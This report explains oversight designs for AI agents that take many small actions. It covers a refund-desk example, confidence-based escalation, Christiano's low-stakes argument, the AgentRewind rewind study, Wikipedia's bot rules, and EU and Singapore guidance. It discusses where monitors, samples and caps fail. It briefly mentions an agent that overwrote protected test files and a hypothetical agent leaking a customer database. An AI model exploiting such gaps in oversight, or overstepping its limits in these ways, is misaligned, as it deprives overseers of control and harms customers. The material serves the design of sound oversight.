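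The early evidence is encouraging but limited. After about three months, the state's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents but said it was too early for firm conclusions. Doctronic had rated the AI's disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months. But the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it, so the state has started an independent review.

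### Letting the agent choose what to escalate

Instead of choosing cases by type or at random, a shop can have the agent escalate those it is unsure about. If the agent's confidence is an accurate estimate of the chance that it is right, the cost rule gives the point at which to escalate:

confidence < 1 − r/(ch)

If a review costs $1 and catches 70% of errors, the agent should escalate a $20 refund when its confidence is below 93%, and a $500 refund when its confidence is below 99.7%.

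Using confidence this way requires it to be well calibrated near the threshold. That is hard to verify for expensive cases, because showing that the error rate is below 0.3% takes at least 1,000 checked cases with confidence near the threshold, so it is simpler to check every $500 refund.

Confidence also has to be generally higher for right decisions than for wrong ones. The agent that reports 97% confidence in every case would escalate none of the $20 refunds and all of the $500 ones, whether or not its decisions were right.

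If the shop has a fixed number of reviews, its confidence scores only need to discriminate between errors and correct cases. It can send the day's 400 lowest-confidence cases to a person, whatever their exact scores. How well this works depends on how many of the 120 errors are among those 400.

| Share of errors in the 400 least confident cases | Errors caught | Losses prevented | Cost of review |
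|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, the same as a random choice | 8 | $168 | $400 |
| 24% | 20 | $400 | $400 |
| 60% | 50 | $1,008 | $400 |

This review is therefore worthwhile only if the tenth of cases where the agent is least confident contains at least about a quarter of the errors. That may not be true of some agents, given that Rabanser and colleagues reported mixed results on how well agents' confidence separates correct actions from errors. Still, the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky supports giving people the uncertain cases.

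Escalation will miss errors that the agent makes confidently. If 40 of the daily errors come from a policy clause that the agent misreads with 99% confidence, the agent will never escalate them to a person. The shop still needs to review a random sample of the cases that the agent did not escalate.

Fixed rules can send some cases to review even when the agent has no doubts about them. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that Doctronic's AI passes uncertain cases to clinicians. The AI must also escalate when information conflicts or a case falls outside set guidelines, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician themselves.

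A company that pays its clinicians for each escalated case saves money if the AI escalates less. Utah says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing from fewer escalations, and requires them to treat escalation as the tool working correctly. Companies in the acne and physical therapy pilots must report their escalation rates, but a rate alone doesn't show whether the AI escalated the right cases.

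To find out what share of the errors fall in the agent's least confident cases, the refund desk could record the agent's confidence for every case and have a person check 200 random cases a day without seeing the scores. After ten days, the reviewer would have found about 42 errors, enough to tell whether the least confident tenth of cases contains about a quarter of the errors or more than half.

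## Which forms of oversight suit frequent, low-stakes actions?

To limit the harm from errors, the shop can have people review every refund, a sample, or the cases the agent escalates. It can also check each refund automatically, cap what the agent pays out, or make refunds easy to reverse. The table compares these options at the refund desk, where a reviewer costs $30 an hour.

| Form of oversight | Errors it stops best | Cost per refund | How quickly it works | Where it fails |
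|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Single wrong decisions | $1, plus the customer's wait | Before the refund, at the reviewers' pace | Reviewers fall behind or approve without looking |
| Live monitoring (watching activity as it happens) | Sudden changes in overall behavior | 6 cents | Within minutes | Single errors that leave the totals unchanged |
| Sample review of 5% | Recurring errors with a cause someone can fix | 5 cents | Within hours or days | Rare disasters |
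| Automatic checks | Errors that a rule or a model can recognize | About 3 cents | Within seconds, before the refund | Errors that no rule covers or that the checking model shares |
| Action limits | Faults that repeat | Almost nothing until the agent reaches the limit | At once, when it does | Errors that stay below the limit |
| Undo | Errors that someone finds in time | Almost nothing until someone uses it | After someone finds the error | Effects outside the shop's control |

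The figure for live monitoring is based on one person watching for eight hours a day. The figure for automatic checks is the cost of a person reviewing the 110 cases a day that the AI reviewer flagged in the earlier example, and it excludes the cost of running the AI.

A limit can stop the agent without showing what went wrong, so someone has to investigate before restarting it.

Srikumar, in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argues that constraints depend on people predicting failures, and that monitoring is for the failures they can't predict. A rule against one particular error, such as refunding the same order twice, does depend on predicting that error, but a cap on total payments requires less foresight. A working cap at Knight Capital would have stopped the unwanted trading whatever its cause. The shop still has to foresee the type of loss, though, because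 a cap on payments can't prevent a leak of customer data.

### Matching oversight to the action

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists three factors for deciding when an agent needs automated live monitoring: the stakes of its actions, their reversibility, and its *affordances*, meaning what its design lets it do, such as choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions. An agent that schedules meetings needs less monitoring than one that deletes records or handles financial data. According to the report, monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agent, and badly tuned alerts can overwhelm the people who receive them.

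The refund agent is hard to place in these categories because a single refund is small, but the report classes financial transactions as irreversible and access to personal data as high-stakes. The shop should therefore apply the factors to each type of action rather than to the agent as a whole. For example, it could block any request for thousands of customer records but allow a $20 payment.

The next table adds two conditions that matter at the refund desk, frequency and shared errors.

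| Form of oversight | Frequent actions | High stakes | Irreversible actions | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Poor | Good if requests are few | Good if requests are few | Good if the reviewer knows the right answer |
| Live monitoring | Good | Often too late | Often too late | Good if the error changes the totals |
| Sample review | Good | Poor | Poor | Good for finding the cause |
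| Automatic checks | Good | Good for errors they cover | Good if they run first | Poor if the checker shares the error |
| Action limits | Good | Good if they cap the size of each action | Limit the number, not the harm from each | Good |
| Undo | Good | Good if fast enough | None | Good if the log shows which actions to reverse |

Errors that share a cause do more damage than unrelated ones before anyone notices, but they can be easier to undo. If the agent misreads one clause of the returns policy and its log records the clause behind each decision, staff can find every affected refund with a single search. They would have to find 120 unrelated errors one at a time.

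### Christiano's argument about low stakes

There is a theoretical argument that frequent, low-stakes actions need only modest oversight, provided it leads to regular corrections. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) looked for a manageable part of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The post considers settings where no small group of decisions matters much, only average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

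In such a setting, developers can train the system on difficult cases as they arise instead of having to foresee them all. If the shop starts selling furniture, the agent may handle furniture refunds badly at first, but it will improve once its training includes them. The mistakes it makes in the meantime do little harm in total if each one is minor.

To make this precise, let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the outcome, including its later consequences. Let k be the delay before a correction takes effect, counted in decisions, and let T be the total number of decisions. The goal is

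total loss compared with an aligned model ≤ constant × ρk√T

The average loss per decision is then at most a constant times ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. Standard results support such a bound for *convex* problems, where training can't get stuck in a poor solution. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so Christiano argues less formally that something similar should hold. The loss is also relative to that of a model that training could realistically find, so errors that even this model makes would remain.

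At the refund desk, ρ is $20. If the shop corrects the agent once a day, k is 4,000 and ρk is $80,000, the loss from a full day of wrong decisions. The formula is too loose to forecast the shop's losses. With the constant set to 1 for illustration, the bound is lower than the loss from getting every refund wrong only when T is greater than k². That takes 4,000 days with daily corrections, or about 63 days with hourly corrections at 500 decisions an hour. The formula is more useful for showing what to reduce, since halving either the stakes or the delay halves the bound.

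The argument also depends on people recognizing errors. Its formal version assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision is. If reviewers share the agent's misreading of a clause, their corrections will reinforce it. Christiano warns that even when every decision is low-stakes, things "can deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand.

Correction must also outpace harm. At Knight Capital, the stakes were low per trade but enormous per correction.

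Finally, the low-stakes condition requires that no available action be disastrous. If the refund agent can publish the customer database, which would cost $1 million, ρ is $1 million rather than $20, however rarely the agent would do it. The shop can restore the condition by giving the agent access to only one customer's record at a time.

Most shops can't retrain a commercial model every day. They can rewrite its instructions, add automatic checks or send some cases to people, but the formula doesn't cover these changes, so they would have to measure whether the changes work.

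### Returning an agent to an earlier state

Being able to undo actions can make more of them low-stakes. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that records an agent's files and conversation at every step. When the agent gets stuck, it can pick an earlier step to return to. The system then restores the files and conversation to that point and adds the agent's note about what went wrong.

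They tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, a program reported the first requirement the work failed. A run ended in failure after five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 tasks completed | GPT-5.4 mini tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
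| Continue, with an AI safety check before each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Rewind to a chosen step | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images without changing six deliberately damaged test files. An agent that could only continue repaired the library but overwrote the test files and couldn't recreate them exactly. An agent that restarted recovered the files but lost its repairs, and failed after 26 restarts. An agent that could rewind returned to the step just before it overwrote the files and kept its earlier work.

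In another test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had already failed and resumed each one with and without rewind. The agent completed 30% of the tasks with rewind and 8% without it. Restoring both the files and the conversation mattered. When the system restored only the conversation, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the main tasks, fewer than with no rewind. The files still contained changes that the agent no longer had a record of making.

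The main tasks suit this method well, because the researchers built them around ordinary operations that are hard to reverse and requirements that can interfere with each other. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, rewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%. Gains on short tasks in the main test were also modest.

The poor result for safety checks shows how much false alarms can disrupt an agent that takes many steps. A check that wrongly blocks 1% of actions will interrupt about 22% of 25-action runs. A better checker might do far less damage, because the one in this experiment was a small model and the system also blocked an action whenever the checker gave an unreadable answer.

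Rewind has two limits for a business. It depended here on a program that alerted the agent to errors in its work, and many workplaces have no such program. It also restores only files in the agent's working folder. It can't undo a network request or a change to an outside service, so it could restore the shop's refund spreadsheet but not recover the money.

The shop can get some of the same benefit by holding each refund for an hour before paying it. At 500 refunds an hour, about $10,000 would be waiting at any time. If a reviewer finds a fault within the hour, the shop can cancel the affected refunds before any money leaves.

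### A combined design for the refund desk

Suppose that the desk handles 4,000 small refunds a day, averaging $20, and also 40 large ones of $500 each. The agent gets 3% of both wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the cases they check. A check costs $1, so by the earlier cost rule, prior review is worthwhile for refunds above about $48. The shop rounds this to $50 and sets four rules:

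1. Refunds of up to $50 go out without approval.
2. A person must approve any larger refund.
3. A person checks every twentieth small refund soon after the agent decides it.
4. The agent stops once it has paid $100,000 in unapproved refunds within 24 hours.

The reviewer makes 240 checks a day, which takes eight hours at two minutes each. Someone else has to cover the reviewer's breaks, or the agent has to pause during them.

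| Design | Cost of checks | Losses from errors | Total on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Approval of every refund | $4,040 | $900 | $4,940 |
| Combined design | $240 | $2,496 | $2,736 |
| Combined design, after fixing a clause that causes 40 errors a day | $240 | $1,724 | $1,964 |

Approving the large refunds costs $40 a day and saves $420. The sample costs $200 and recovers at most $84 directly, so at first it loses money. It pays for itself if it leads the shop to the faulty clause, and it also limits losses on bad days. Suppose the agent stops whenever the reviewer finds three errors in five consecutive checks. If the agent starts getting every case wrong, it will make about 90 wrong decisions before it stops, at a cost of about $1,800. With errors scattered at the usual 3%, the rule would cause a false alarm about once every 90 days.

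The cap matters when those checks fail. In the worst case, every unapproved refund is wrong, the reviewer notices nothing, and all 40 large refunds are wrong but approved anyway. The most the shop can then pay out in a day is

$100,000 + 40 × $500 = $120,000

This figure is high because the cap has to allow for legitimate refunds. Small refunds total $80,000 on an ordinary day and would total $96,000 on a busy sale day with 4,800 requests. An hourly cap would be tighter. Ordinary refunds total $10,000 an hour, so the shop could set the cap at $12,500 and require someone to look for a fault before restarting the agent. The worst loss before that inspection would be $12,500, plus $2,500 if the reviewer had wrongly approved five large refunds.

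If the cap resets at midnight, a faulty agent could pay out $100,000 just before midnight and another $100,000 just after, so the cap should apply to any 24-hour period. The shop also has to limit the total refunded per order. Otherwise, an agent that refunds ten items separately at $45 each could pay out $450 without approval.

A payment cap also doesn't catch wrongful refusals. An agent that refuses every request never reaches the cap, but it could wrong thousands of customers in a day, so the shop also needs an alarm for unusually low payments. The cap doesn't cover a leaked database either, which at the rate given earlier would cost more on average than all the routine errors.

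### Wikipedia's bots

For many years, Wikipedia has let automated programs called bots make frequent small edits. The English-language edition's bot policy sets high standards for them because they can edit far faster than people, each edit gets less scrutiny, and a malfunction can cause severe disruption.

The policy requires approval for each task a bot performs, not each edit. The bot's operator describes exactly what it will do, and a group of experienced volunteers usually asks for a short supervised trial before deciding. A completely new task normally needs separate approval. The operator remains responsible for the bot and must repair any damage it does.

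A bot should make no more than 20 edits a minute unless it has explicit approval for a higher rate. That still allows 28,800 edits a day, about seven times the refund agent's volume, so people can't check them all. But the limit means that if someone stops a faulty bot after ten minutes, they have at most 200 bad edits to reverse.

Other features make it easier to stop a bot and reverse its edits. A bot edits from its own labeled account, and each page has a public history from which anyone can restore an earlier version. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions. However, Wikipedia hides approved bots' edits by default in its list of recent changes, which keeps the list readable but means that fewer people will happen to see an error.

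Wikipedia's bot policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections, because nobody can foresee every false positive. It allows exceptions when the community accepts a certain rate of false positives, as it did for ClueBot NG, which uses a neural network to detect and reverse vandalism. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), an editor complained that the bot had reversed edits made in good faith. Another editor, Crispy1989, replied that the false-positive rate was set at 0.25%, which people generally considered acceptable in exchange for removing over half of all vandalism. Allowing more false positives would let the bot catch more vandalism.

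A false-positive rate of 0.25% means that the bot reverses 0.25% of good edits, but the share of its reversals that are wrong can be much higher. Suppose the bot checks 100,000 edits, of which 5% are vandalism. It would correctly reverse about 2,500 edits and wrongly reverse about 240 good ones, so about 9% of its reversals would be wrong. If only 1% of edits were vandalism, a third would be wrong. An acceptable false-positive rate therefore depends on how common vandalism is and how much harm a wrong reversal does. On Wikipedia the text is easy to restore, but a newcomer whose first edit disappears may not come back.

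These rules suit the refund desk's simplest work, such as refunding a canceled order. They offer less guidance for work that requires judgment. Such work is a main reason to use an AI agent, and Wikipedia usually doesn't let bots do it unsupervised.

### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design *high-risk* AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match each system's risks, autonomy and context. As appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it safely. This legal category includes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring, but an ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

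The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, though the law exempts some uses in areas such as policing and border control.

These rules don't apply yet. *Article 113* sets a general application date of August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed the high-risk requirements. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

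Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does too little about the bias that comes from a system's design and the setting where people use it. For example, a provider can warn about automation bias, but the employer decides whether a reviewer sees 40 cases a day or 4,000.

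Singapore launched guidance for organizations specifically on AI agents in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. It recommends approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, along with automatic alerts and limits such as caps on how often an agent can use a tool. If no one is available to approve an action, the system should block it.

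The framework lists payments among its examples of irreversible actions. Applied literally, that would require 4,000 approvals a day at the refund desk. But elsewhere it describes requiring approval only for payments above a chosen amount, as in the combined design.

IMDA also advises organizations to check whether approvals are still meaningful, and suggests that a low rejection rate or very quick decisions may be signs of rubber-stamping. But a low rejection rate is hard to interpret by itself. If the refund agent gets 3% of cases wrong and a careful reviewer catches 70% of those errors, the reviewer will reject only 2.1% of cases. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches would be a better test.

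In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a business software company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. To divide up the work, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo the error, and whether a person could realistically review the request.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with a biweekly review of a sample |
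| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, updates to live systems | Nothing |

Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in license fees, but the case study gives no error rates. Dayos also classifies access requests as fully reversible, which is doubtful. If the agent gives the wrong person access, that person may read restricted information before the company withdraws the access.

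### Should a person approve every consequential action?

The case for requiring approval of consequential actions is strong when one mistake could do lasting harm. A cap can't undo a database leak, and checking a sample of actions will probably miss the one that caused it. Approval also makes a particular person accountable. At X0PA, a recruitment company in IMDA's framework, agents score and rank candidates, but people remain in charge of shortlisting and final selection.

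Critics reply that such approval often becomes a formality. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". In the approval experiment with Claude Code, most testers accepted a dangerous command, which supports this concern. Passi and Singh want oversight to include later audits, live monitoring and the ability to steer an agent as it works. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, endorses a proposal by a researcher named Green to rely less on individual overseers and more on institutional oversight, in which an organization must justify and evaluate its use of an AI system and submit it to democratic review.

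Part of the dispute is about how many actions count as consequential. If every payment counts, the refund desk needs 17 reviewers, and the critics are probably right about what will happen. If only refunds above $50 count, one person can properly examine the 40 requests a day in less than an hour and a half. But if the desk grows a hundredfold, it will have 4,000 large refunds a day, and the shop will face the same problem again.

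Institutional oversight, which resembles Wikipedia's approval of a bot's task, can prevent a company from using an unsuitable agent, but it can't catch a single bad command from an agent that is usually reliable. Requiring approval for each command can, but only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to recognize the danger.

When there are too many consequential actions to approve, it is usually better to limit what the agent can do. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, reduced approval requests from its coding agents by letting users run them in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a command can affect. Tencent's coding agent instead lets users permanently approve some commands for a project, and requests approval again if a later command looks suspicious. This also saves time, but it relies on the software to detect the suspicious command. A sandbox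 limits the damage even when nobody notices the danger, as long as it contains nothing valuable.
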